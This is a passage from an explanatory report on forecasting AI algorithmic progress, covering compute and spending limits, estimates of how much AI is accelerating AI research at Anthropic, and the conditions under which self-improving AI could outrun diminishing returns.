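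The largest models are the hardest to study, because only a few companies can afford to repeat a training run at that scale. Ho and Whitfill expect experiments to narrow the range of estimates but not to settle every question. For example, no experiment would show what happens when research effort rises a thousandfold in a few months, because nobody has observed such an increase. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that estimates of r are incomplete for predicting the effects of such an increase, because they leave out how quickly better technology improves a field's ability to use large amounts of research at once. That ability is limited because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

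Companies could improve the estimates sooner by publishing records they already have. Cunningham and colleagues ask for figures on how fast algorithmic efficiency grows inside each laboratory, what share of technical advances AI systems produce, and how research spending is divided among people, data, experiments and AI labour. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring such reports, partly to get better estimates of r.

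## Would AI progress slow if research effort stopped growing as fast?

Progress would probably slow unless AI systems took over enough of the research to make up the difference. If research effort stayed at today's level, algorithmic progress would drop from 3-fold a year to about 2-fold or less within a year, and to 1.2-fold or 1.3-fold after five years. This forecast includes only people and computing power as inputs. Both are still growing quickly and, as expected, progress has not slowed yet.

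The argument for a slowdown has three premises:

1. The same research effort yields a smaller percentage improvement as algorithms become more efficient (β is positive).
2. Algorithms have kept improving at a steady rate because research effort has roughly tripled every year.
3. Companies cannot keep multiplying their staff and chips at that rate.

If all three premises are true, progress slows when research effort grows more slowly. The first premise is less certain than the fall in research productivity. If crowding caused the whole fall, the extra researchers achieved almost nothing, and companies could stop expanding without slowing progress. In computer chess, though, Erdil and colleagues found that crowding and ideas getting harder to find both contributed.

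### If effort stayed at today's level

In the idea production function, the growth rate of efficiency is g = θ · A^(−β) · E^λ. When effort E is fixed, only A^(−β) can change. Efficiency A grows at rate g, so A^(−β) shrinks at rate β · g, and g shrinks with it:

dg/dt = −β · g²

The square appears because faster progress uses up the available improvements sooner. The equation also means that 1/g rises by β every year. If g starts at g₀, then after t years 1/g = 1/g₀ + βt, and therefore:

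g = g₀ / (1 + β · g₀ · t)

If progress starts at 3-fold a year, g₀ is ln 3, or 1.10. With β = 1, the growth rate after one year is 1.10 / 2.10 = 0.52, or 1.7-fold a year. After five years it is 1.10 / 6.49 = 0.17, or 1.2-fold a year. With β = 0.5, the pace is 2.0-fold a year after one year and 1.3-fold after five. These figures don't depend on how much work researchers duplicate, because the exponent λ has dropped out.

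Efficiency keeps rising in this scenario. With β = 1, it rises by the same absolute amount every year, which is a shrinking percentage of the total. After five years, algorithms would be 6.5 times as efficient as at the start, compared with 243 times if the old pace had continued.

The starting pace has little effect on the pace five years later. If algorithms now improve 10-fold a year and β is 1, the pace after five years is still 1.2-fold a year. A faster pace today could also mean that β is lower than 1. If effort has been tripling each year, λ is 1 and progress has held steady at 10-fold a year, β would be about 0.5, and the pace after five years would be 1.4-fold a year.

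Progress would slow more sharply if companies also stopped enlarging their training runs, because some of the measured progress comes from methods that save more compute in larger models.

### If effort kept growing, but half as fast

A milder slowdown is more likely than a complete freeze. If the growth rate of research effort halved, measured as the logarithm of the yearly growth factor, effort would grow 1.7-fold a year instead of tripling. In the long run g_A = r · g_E, so the rate of algorithmic progress would halve too. If r is 1, algorithms would end up improving 1.7-fold a year.

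The change takes a few years. As in the chess example, the pace of progress changes at a rate of λ · g_E − β · g_A. With both exponents at 1, this is 0.55 − 1.10 at first, so the pace falls at a rate of about 55 per cent a year. The difference then narrows as progress slows, and the pace levels off. With lower exponents the adjustment is slower:

| Research effort | β and λ | Pace after 1 year | Pace after 5 years | Total gain in 5 years |
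|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triples every year | any equal values | 3-fold | 3-fold | 243-fold |
| Grows 1.7-fold a year | 0.5 | 2.4-fold | 1.9-fold | 48-fold |
| Grows 1.7-fold a year | 1 | 2.2-fold | 1.8-fold | 30-fold |
| Stays level | 0.5 | 2.0-fold | 1.3-fold | 14-fold |
| Stays level | 1 | 1.7-fold | 1.2-fold | 6.5-fold |

### Staff, money and power

Staff growth has the clearest limit. OpenAI planned to employ 8,000 people by the end of 2026, and if that number then doubled every year, it would pass 250,000 by the end of 2031. One company can hire from its rivals, but the field has to train new researchers or attract them from other work.

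A limit on staff would not stop research effort from growing, because people account for only about a third of research spending. If staff stopped growing while experiment compute kept growing 3.3-fold a year, effort would still grow about 2.2-fold a year. This assumes that each input keeps its present weight, which becomes less realistic the further the two diverge.

The growth of computing power therefore matters more, and it depends largely on money. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle more than quadrupled their combined capital spending, from about $97 billion in 2020 to over $400 billion in 2025. He expects it to pass $800 billion in 2026 and to exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time. The companies would then have to fund further growth through borrowing, outside investors or higher revenue.

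Most forecasters expect this spending to grow more slowly by 2028. The Chinese news report *算力狂欢的“倒计时”，投行测算AI资本开支拐点渐近* (文, 2026) collects several forecasts, and *Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth* (Read) gives those of the bank UBS. The forecasts cover somewhat different groups of companies.

| Forecaster | Growth in spending, 2027 | Growth in spending, 2028 |
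|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan | nearly doubles, to $1.4 trillion | close to flat from early in the year |
| Goldman Sachs | 50%, to $1.2 trillion | not given |
| UBS | 25% | 6% |
| Entext | about 25% | not given |
| Morgan Stanley | not given | 12% |
| Capital Economics | not given | falls about 10% |

Apollo's *Peak Growth in AI Capex May Be Behind Us* puts the consensus forecast for AI capex at about $1 trillion in 2026 and $2 trillion in 2030, or growth of 19 per cent a year.

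Computing power would grow faster than spending because chips improve. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about 4-fold a year over the past decade, while investment in hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year. Better hardware contributed roughly the remaining factor of 1.6. If spending grew 12 per cent a year and chips kept improving at that rate, purchases of computing power would grow 1.8-fold a year, and eventually so would the total stock. With staff growing 20 per cent a year, research effort would then grow about 1.6-fold a year instead of 3-fold. At an r of 1, algorithms would eventually improve 1.6-fold a year too.

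Even that could be optimistic if chips are scarce. In spring 2026, Todd reported in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the price of computing had historically fallen about 30 per cent a year but had just risen 30 per cent in four months. If prices stopped falling, constant spending would buy the same amount of new computing power each year.

Electricity could limit construction before money does. JPMorgan expects the industry to add 151 gigawatts of data-centre capacity between 2027 and 2031, for $7 trillion. That new capacity would use about 1,300 terawatt-hours a year if it ran constantly. The International Energy Agency projected in November 2026 that all the world's data centres would use 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from about 485 in 2025. The two forecasts are hard to reconcile, even allowing for idle capacity and the extra year. The agency lists slow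 grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment among the obstacles.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that compute per frontier model could keep growing at current rates until about 2030 without reaching a fundamental limit in chip manufacturing or energy. Local opposition has had only a modest effect on data-centre construction so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data-centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026, and $85 billion worth over three years. The $85 billion is about a tenth of what the five largest spenders will invest in 2026 alone.

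Training compute may grow more slowly even where chips are available. In *AI in 2040*, a podcast recorded in 2025, Sevilla and Edelman point out that companies had achieved 5-fold yearly growth in training compute partly by training for longer. They expect runs to stop getting longer at around three to six months, because a company that starts later can use better chips and algorithms, and because a long run delays the product. Without longer runs, training compute grows about 2.5- to 3-fold a year. Shorter runs might leave more chips free for experiments, so a limit on run length would slow the growth of effective compute more than it would slow research.

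### Running out of GDP

Spending growth has to end eventually because AI can't use more than the whole economy's output. Cunningham and colleagues mention a forthcoming essay by their co-author Basil Halperin, "Running out of GDP", which they say is about the risk that productivity will grow too slowly to support continued investment in AI research.

Growth in AI hardware spending could have to slow within a few years. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the planned American data centres would cost an average of 3.6 per cent of US GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than the railway or electrification booms took. By a rough calculation, if spending started at that share and grew 2.5-fold a year, as hardware investment has, it would exceed all of GDP within four years.

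Raising economic growth from 4.5 to 10 per cent would postpone the limit by only about three months. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, consider 4 to 5 per cent a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years and more than 10 per cent extremely unlikely.

Investors would probably stop well before then unless AI earned enough to repay them. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) treats continued exponential growth in compute as conditional on such earnings. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that funding can't sustain the current pace beyond about 2029 without a transformative commercial success. Without one, it might take until about 2050 to repeat this decade's increase in the compute used for pretraining.

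That commercial success may already have begun. By Todd's count, the revenue of frontier AI companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. The big technology companies' capital spending has grown more slowly. Revenue growth can postpone the slowdown by several years, but GDP also limits revenue, so it can't keep multiplying indefinitely.

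### A forecast for AI agents

Whitfill and colleagues worked out what slower growth in compute would do to time horizons. From 2019 to 2025, the length of software task that AI systems could complete half the time doubled about every seven months. Their model makes the time horizon a function of effective compute, so it grows both when training runs get larger and when algorithms improve. They assume that algorithmic progress depends only on experiment compute, and that experiments and training runs each take a constant share of a company's research compute. This gives:

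growth of time horizon = 0.45 × (1 + r) × growth of compute

The 0.45 means that 1 per cent more compute lengthened the time horizon by 0.45 per cent in the Llama and Qwen families. In the bracket, the 1 represents larger training runs and r better algorithms. With Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI, compute growing 3.7-fold a year and r at 0.95, the formula gives a doubling time of about seven months, which matches the actual trend. If compute growth halved, the doubling time would rise to 14 months, because training runs and algorithms would both improve half as fast.

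To estimate dates, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projections of its computing budget, reported by The Information, in which compute grows at close to its old rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. AI systems would then reach a 50 per cent success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 as the old trend implies. The delay for an 80 per cent success rate is longer, at seven years, because AI systems would reach that rate later and more of the remaining improvement would fall in the slow period.

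Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference to the result. When Whitfill and colleagues did so and kept the growth in researchers unchanged, halving compute growth still reduced the growth of time horizons by about 45 per cent. The relationship between compute and time horizon matters much more. The largest models in the two families improved somewhat less than a straight line would predict. If the returns to extra compute are really declining, the delay for week-long tasks rises from two years to seven.

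There are also reasons to expect shorter delays. Todd reports that time horizons have grown faster since 2024, and Anson Ho of Epoch AI found that models improved over the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute. This fits poorly with a fixed ratio between compute and time horizons, unless experiment compute grew much faster than training compute. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that the forecast also excludes any contribution from AI researchers. Mertens and colleagues also warn that frontier progress may slow significantly if compute growth does, but their estimate of how much compute contributes is probably too high.

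### Is it safer to trust the trend?

Forecasters have often wrongly predicted the end of a steady trend. In *Is Science Slowing Down?*, Scott Alexander (2018) argued that exponentially growing effort normally brings steady progress. He calculated that if progress scaled with the number of researchers, the American economy would have been growing by about 50 per cent a year by 2018. Psychology began with perhaps ten researchers and ten great insights, and nobody expects 100,000 psychologists to produce 100,000 great insights per generation.

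This supports the first premise of the slowdown argument, since it means a field needs more and more researchers to maintain its pace. When someone at a conference objected that science must stagnate once the world runs out of researchers, Alexander replied that such common-sense objections have often been wrong. A forecaster in 1970 would have thought it absurd that a chip could hold a million transistors within twenty years, but the trend continued.

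However, the chip industry increased its research 18-fold while chip density kept to its trend. Halperin's *Macrohistory in Six Facts* describes American income per person as growing at a remarkably steady 2 per cent a year for 150 years, a period that included the arrival of electricity, cars and computers, but US research effort rose 23-fold after the 1930s. Neither trend, then, shows what happens when effort stops growing. People are also more likely to remember trends that lasted than trends that ended early. Alexander accepts that trends can break, and noted in 2018 that Moore's law seemed to be slowing.

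The past record is better evidence against the third premise. Chip companies did multiply their research 18-fold after 1971, and AI spending has kept growing despite many doubts that it would. Alexander also expected AI to become able to do science, which would make a shortage of people matter much less.

Recent results show no slowdown. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI uses to combine many benchmarks into one score, has risen faster since early 2024 than before. Its top score had been rising about 14 points a year since September 2024, and in November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, beating the previous one by 5 points. In October 2026, Todd reviewed 18 months of AI forecasts and found that almost everyone's were too low. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised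 revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies reached $100 billion in July.

These results are a good reason to doubt forecasts that spending will level off in 2028. But they are weak evidence about what would happen if it did, because inputs grew rapidly throughout. The largest technology companies roughly doubled their capital spending in 2026, and AI laboratories greatly increased their use of AI agents. Trend extrapolation and the idea production function both predict continued fast progress when inputs grow this quickly.

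### When the line should bend

Trend extrapolation and the idea production function give different forecasts only when the growth rate of research effort changes. Trend extrapolation gives a 243-fold gain over the next five years whether companies keep tripling their research effort every year or hold it constant. The idea production function with r = 1 also gives 243-fold if effort keeps tripling, but between 6.5-fold and 14-fold if effort stays constant. A forecaster using the production function has to track staff, experiment compute and AI labour together, since rapid growth in one can offset a slowdown in another.

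If capital spending levels off in early 2028, most of the resulting slowdown in algorithmic progress would come over the following few years. Data centres take years to build, and JPMorgan notes that much of the money companies raise in 2027 is for projects in 2028, so compute for experiments would keep growing quickly for a while.

Outsiders might not notice a slowdown at first. Estimates of the current pace range from 1.6-fold to 10-fold a year, so a drop from 3-fold to 2.4-fold would fall well within the uncertainty. The difference would be much easier to see after five years, when the total gain would be 30-fold to 48-fold if effort had grown half as fast, compared with 243-fold on the old trend. If all three inputs had slowed for that long and efficiency was still tripling every year, β would have to be close to zero, and the case for a slowdown would be wrong.

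## How much does AI speed up AI research now?

AI probably makes researchers at the leading companies between two and ten times as productive. Most estimates near the low end date from the spring and summer of 2026. The high end comes from the autumn, when METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before and guessed that AI was the main reason. Nobody has measured the effect directly. That would require comparing researchers who use AI with similar researchers who don't, and few developers now agree to work without it.

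These are estimates of labour uplift, which is how many times faster researchers would have to work without AI to match what they do with it. If the uplift is 3, a team with AI gets as much done in a month as it would in three months without it. The overall pace of progress rises by less than that, since it also depends on computing power.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October 2026, interviewing about fifteen Anthropic employees and examining internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development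 amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), though AI companies let it use their models for free.

METR measured Anthropic's progress with AECI, the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which covers tasks with checkable answers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judges overall that the pace on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled, though its staff would not be surprised if the multiple were near 1.3 or 3.

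METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It had no decisive evidence for this, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), and Anthropic's own staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed. METR is more confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, as Lorica (2026) explains in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Other factors besides AI probably did contribute in late 2025.

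Outsiders can't check the 80 per cent figure. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other AI developers move faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic's estimate is close to METR's. In a public risk report of August 2026, the company described the speed-up from AI as considerable but less than a doubling. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), a private version of the report put the central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), its staff agreed that the models of mid-July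 posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

### Did the pace really double?

The estimate of 1.9 depends on how METR analyses the data. Other reasonable choices give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR says this last figure may be lower because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because its models are less finely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. According to EconoTimes, METR also says that Anthropic had previously improved more slowly than its rivals, which makes any later speed-up look larger.

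Part of the recent gain in scores may be a one-time jump from Anthropic's larger Mythos models. The scores of released models alone could be explained by a single jump when Mythos arrived, with growth otherwise continuing at the old rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that this explanation fails once unreleased models are included, and that including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's data and found that they also fit a single jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. A one-time gain from a larger model wouldn't repeat every year, so forecasts depend on how much of the gain came from the jump.

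Another possible explanation for the speedup is a change in training methods rather than AI assistance. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts that began in 2024, that OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. The pace of Anthropic's models also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's acceleration, so Anthropic may have sped up a year later because of the same change in training methods.

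Epoch AI had already linked the earlier, industry-wide acceleration to reasoning models, which improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models on three of its four measures. This is compatible with METR's view that other factors helped in late 2025. The disagreement is over why progress is still fast a year later. OpenAI's faster pace also lasted well beyond 2024 without much help from agents, so a lasting speed-up is weak evidence that AI is doing the research. METR's reasons for thinking otherwise are redacted.

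### From faster models to faster researchers

If AI really has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers far more than twice as productive, and Cotra (2026) calculates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

AI assistance speeds up algorithmic progress but not the growth of training runs. If algorithms normally provide two thirds of the progress, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast for the overall pace to double, because 2/3 × 2.5 + 1/3 = 2. If they provide half, they have to improve 3 times as fast. Cotra puts the speedup in algorithmic progress at 2.5 to 3 times, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because it is uncertain how much progress has accelerated and how much of the acceleration is due to AI.

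Cotra also assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally for algorithmic progress, which gives each an exponent of one half:

pace of algorithmic progress ∝ labour^0.5 × experiment compute^0.5

If experiment compute stays on its old trend, the whole increase in pace has to come from labour. Doubling the pace then takes 4 (2²) times as much labour, and tripling it takes 9 (3²) times as much. So AI must have sped up researchers by a factor of 4 to 9 when the acceleration began.

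The uplift then has to keep growing, because faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner while staff numbers still grow at about the old rate. Cotra thinks that after several months of faster progress, the uplift might need to be about 10, with a wide margin of error.

How far the uplift has to rise depends on β, the exponent for how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose algorithms had been improving 3-fold a year and AI makes them improve 2.5 times as fast, which at first takes an uplift of about 6. After three months, algorithms are about 1.5 times as efficient as they would otherwise have been. If β and λ are both 1, keeping up the pace then takes 1.5 times the research effort, which requires about 2.3 times the labour and so an uplift of 14. After six months, the required uplift is about 33. If β is 0.5 and λ is still 1, the required uplift is only about 9 after three months and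 14 after six.

An uplift of 33 is almost three times the highest staff estimate METR came across. If AI has driven most of Anthropic's acceleration for six months or more, either ideas are not getting harder to find as quickly as the usual estimates suggest, or something besides labour has contributed.

Cotra finds that an uplift of 10 agrees surprisingly well with the figure of about 12 that Anthropic staff reported informally. But those reports came from internal Slack polls, and EconoTimes describes 12 as the top of the range in October 2026. METR gave the polls little weight because people had answered without much thought.

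A labour uplift of 10 is also a much stronger claim than it may seem. Cotra compares it to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes in the outside world. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less, since they would duplicate work and wait for one another. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much however many people it hired.

### How much labour uplift would double progress?

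The exponents in Cotra's second step are judgements, and the answer is sensitive to them. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from spring 2026, Ryan Greenblatt proposed exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for experiment compute, and assumed that algorithms provide two thirds of AI progress. If the other third is unchanged, doubling the overall pace requires algorithmic progress to be 2.5 times as fast. That takes a labour uplift of 2.5^(1/0.55), or about 5.3, before accounting for ideas getting harder to find.

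Greenblatt also considers labour exponents of 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible. The required uplift falls to 3.7 with an exponent of 0.7 and rises to 21 with 0.3, where experiments are the main constraint. He also estimates that the timelines model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would require an uplift of about 8.

Anthropic seemed to think that doubling overall progress would take a much larger productivity uplift. Its April 2026 report on Mythos put the uplift at about 4 and said that it would need to be roughly ten times as large for AI to double overall progress. Greenblatt is very sceptical of this claim. In his formula, an uplift of 40 would make overall progress more than five times as fast.

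Six months later, METR found a roughly twofold acceleration, most of it probably due to AI. Nobody had reported an uplift close to 40. Greenblatt had also been too cautious. In spring he put the uplift at about 1.55, which by his formula speeds up overall progress by only 18 per cent. Mowshowitz reports that he had expected AI to make progress 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast during 2026.

### Credit for the extra computing power

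Cotra's calculation assumes that experiment compute stays on its earlier trend. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to increase experiment compute, because more productive researchers have more ideas worth testing.

Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's exponents. In that formula, the value of one more chip depends on the amount of labour per chip. If AI makes researchers twice as productive, the company can double its experiment compute before an extra chip is worth less than before. So if AI multiplies labour by K, a company that spends its money well also multiplies experiment compute by K, and algorithmic progress speeds up by K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K.

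On a logarithmic scale, labour contributes 55 per cent of this speed-up and compute 45 per cent. Applying that split to METR's 80 per cent attributes 44 per cent of the acceleration to AI, 36 per cent to experiment compute and 20 per cent to everything else. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but experiments are a separate use of chips. Tadepalli also quotes an Anthropic researcher who says that ideas and compute now limit the work and code no longer does.

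The calculation assumes that each extra unit of computing power costs the same. Tadepalli concedes that this is probably false, according to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post. Anthropic has to buy more chips or take them from training runs and customers. The faster the cost rises, the fewer chips it adds and the more of the acceleration is credited to AI.

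For AI to get 80 per cent of the credit it shares with compute, the cost of an additional unit of compute would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling of compute. A company whose researchers became twice as productive would then add only about 23 per cent more experiment compute, instead of doubling it. Chips were scarce in 2026, but a 2.5-fold rise per doubling is very steep.

Anthropic may also have been slow to move chips to experiments. METR's figure would hold only if Anthropic had made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year. Tadepalli doubts it was that slow, because leading laboratories pay close attention to how they use their chips.

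The figure would also hold if labour had an exponent of about 0.9, but company accounts suggest a lower one. One-third of research spending goes to staff, and if that share reflects labour's contribution, AI's part of the acceleration falls further, to about 27 per cent.

This dispute is partly about what it means to credit AI or compute with the acceleration. Without AI, Anthropic would have had little reason to add the extra compute, so nearly all of the acceleration that Tadepalli divides between the two would disappear. Tadepalli suggests that METR may therefore have credited AI with compute's effect. With AI but without the extra compute, a bit more than half of the acceleration would remain. A government considering a limit on research compute would need to know how much of the acceleration depends on that compute, and Tadepalli thinks his answer favours such limits.

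The choice also has a large effect on the labour uplift that one infers from METR's results. With Greenblatt's assumptions, and before allowing for ideas getting harder to find, the required uplift is:

| Overall speed-up to explain | Speed-up of algorithmic progress | Labour uplift if experiment compute stays on its old path | Labour uplift if experiment compute rises by the same factor |
|---|---|---|---|
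| 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 1.8 | 2.2 | 4.2 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 12 | 4 |

The row for 1.8 corresponds to METR's central view, that the pace doubled and AI caused 80 per cent of the increase. The corresponding labour uplift is about 4 if Anthropic kept experiment compute on its old path, and about 2 if it expanded experiments to match. One of the three measurements in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* is how the company divides its computing power, so a few years of these figures might show which estimate is closer to the truth.

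### Asking the researchers

People are poor judges of how much AI helps them, so asking them is an unreliable way to measure its effect. In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which it randomly chose the tasks on which experienced open-source developers could use AI. The developers believed that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but tasks took 19 per cent longer when they could use it (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent).

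The models in that trial are now far out of date, and METR (2026) thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026. Its follow-up experiment could not show by how much. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who took part, and it couldn't reliably time developers who ran several agents at once. People who expected AI to be useful were also less willing to join a study that might make them work without it. AI Futures Project gives the follow-up's result as an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which is probably too low because those people were less willing to join.

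In a METR (2026) survey that asked about speed and value separately, the median participant reported working 3 times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Speed overstates the benefit because people use AI for things they would otherwise have skipped. An agent might take a minute to make a chart that would have taken an hour, which is 60 times as fast, but the chart may have been barely worth making. On a single question about value, respondents estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected a factor of 2.5 by March 2027.

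In Anthropic's own survey in spring 2026, staff typically estimated that AI made them about 4 times as productive. Redwood Research objected that Anthropic had published almost no details of the survey, not even what it meant by productivity. Greenblatt thought that employees who had considered the question in detail would put the labour uplift closer to 1.5 times. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no" in that survey.

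### Counting lines of code

Kwa (2026) starts from the amount of code that Anthropic's staff produce, rather than from self-reports. In the second quarter of 2026, the average contributor merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa, who works at METR, says that some colleagues disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

If researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and AI helps them with nothing else, a formula like Cotra's, but with coding's share of a researcher's time as the exponent, gives a labour uplift of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

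This result barely changes with how well coding can substitute for other research work, because researchers adjust how they spend their time. If extra code is of little use without more thinking and planning, they move time out of coding. To produce the observed 8-fold increase in code, they must then write it about 23 times as fast, and the time this frees for other work brings the uplift to 2.75. If code can replace most other work, they spend nearly all their time coding. A 4.2-fold increase in coding speed is then enough to produce 8 times as much code, and the uplift is 3.1.

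Kwa's estimate drops to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI speeds up routine code more than critical code, which seems likely. It drops further if AI uses more lines to do the same job. Ten developers in METR's 2025 trial wrote about 1.8 times as much code per task when they could use AI (interval 1.2 to 2.6). If Anthropic's code has become longer by the same factor, its useful output has grown only 4.4-fold and the uplift is about 2. Researchers may also write code that hardly advances their research, sometimes because coding has become fun.

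Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the 8-fold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. However, Kwa's calculation leaves out any help with reading, planning or analysing results. If AI made that work 1.3 times as fast, for example, the estimated uplift would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. Weighing these points, Kwa settles on an uplift of about 2.5.

| Source | Evidence | Period | Labour uplift |
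|---|---|---|---|
| METR's survey | Self-reported value of work | Early 2026 | 1.4 to 2 |
| Redwood Research | Greenblatt's judgement | Spring 2026 | 1.55 |
| Anthropic's survey | Self-reported productivity | Spring 2026 | about 4 |
| Kwa | Amount of code | Second quarter of 2026 | about 2.5 |
| Anthropic's Slack polls | Informal self-reports | October 2026 | up to 12 |
| Cotra | Overall pace of progress | October 2026 | about 10 |

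Better models probably explain part of the rise during 2026, but an increase in labour uplift from 2.5 to 10 in a few months would be extraordinary. Kwa's estimate is much easier to reconcile with METR's if Anthropic also expanded its experiments, because an uplift of 2.5 would then be enough to double the overall pace. Kwa's estimate could also be right without extra compute if the true acceleration was smaller. By Greenblatt's formula, an uplift of 2.5 would make overall progress about 1.4 times as fast, which matches METR's estimate when all developers' models are included.

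### What AI does without a human lead

Most of this uplift comes from people working with AI. Anthropic also estimates that Claude itself led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The estimate relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work.

Claude's share of the work is hard to convert into a labour uplift. If Claude took over 26 per cent of the tasks and people did the rest at their old speed, they would finish about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). For a total uplift of 10, AI would also have to make people more than seven times as fast at the work they still lead. The rise since February shows how quickly Claude's role is growing, if the ratings are consistent from month to month.

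AI could also help by choosing better experiments, which has the same effect as adding computing power. If the effect were equal to doubling the compute for experiments, Greenblatt's formula implies that algorithmic progress would be about 1.4 times as fast, even if researchers worked no faster.

AI systems have so far done poorly at inventing new methods themselves. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes early results from InnovationEval, Epoch AI's test of whether models can match a recent human invention they have not seen. The invention was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents could run experiments with thousands of dollars' worth of computing time and were free to find any new technique that worked as well. Their best attempts achieved 15 per cent of the human technique's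 improvement.

InnovationEval has so far used only one invention, which may have been unusually hard to match. But its result fits METR's finding that AI systems at Anthropic had not yet carried out major, high-impact model-training work on their own. Owen and Bye cite evidence that AI can already write software for AI research, create datasets and optimise a defined metric. In InnovationEval, models instead had to find an idea that was new to them and make it work from start to finish. AI that is good at well-defined tasks can save researchers a great deal of time while people still supply many of the new methods.

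## Could AI that improves itself outrun diminishing returns?

AI that improves itself could outrun diminishing returns if each improvement in algorithms added enough AI labour to make the next one come sooner. In the simplest model, this happens when the return to research, r, is above 1, and published estimates of r range from below 1 to above it. A calibration from September 2026 suggests that AI's feedback on its own progress was at most a little over half as strong as it would need to be for this to happen.

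Cunningham and colleagues quote the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" bring about an intelligence explosion. He left out diminishing returns. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, AI systems could keep designing better successors, but more and more slowly.

### Why the threshold is r = 1

Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips never changes. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, as Epoch AI describes the loop, and those researchers find still better algorithms. Research effort E is then proportional to efficiency A times the stock of chips K. Putting A · K in place of E in the idea production function gives:

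growth rate of A = θ · K^λ · A^(λ − β)

Only A changes on the right-hand side. As A rises, growth speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if λ is smaller. Since r is λ/β, the dividing line is r = 1. Each doubling of A multiplies the time needed for the next doubling by 2^(β − λ).

For example, suppose efficiency used to double every eight months, and the arrival of AI researchers makes progress eight times as fast. The first doubling then takes one month. With λ at 1, the next ones take:

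| r | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 month | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 2.8 months |
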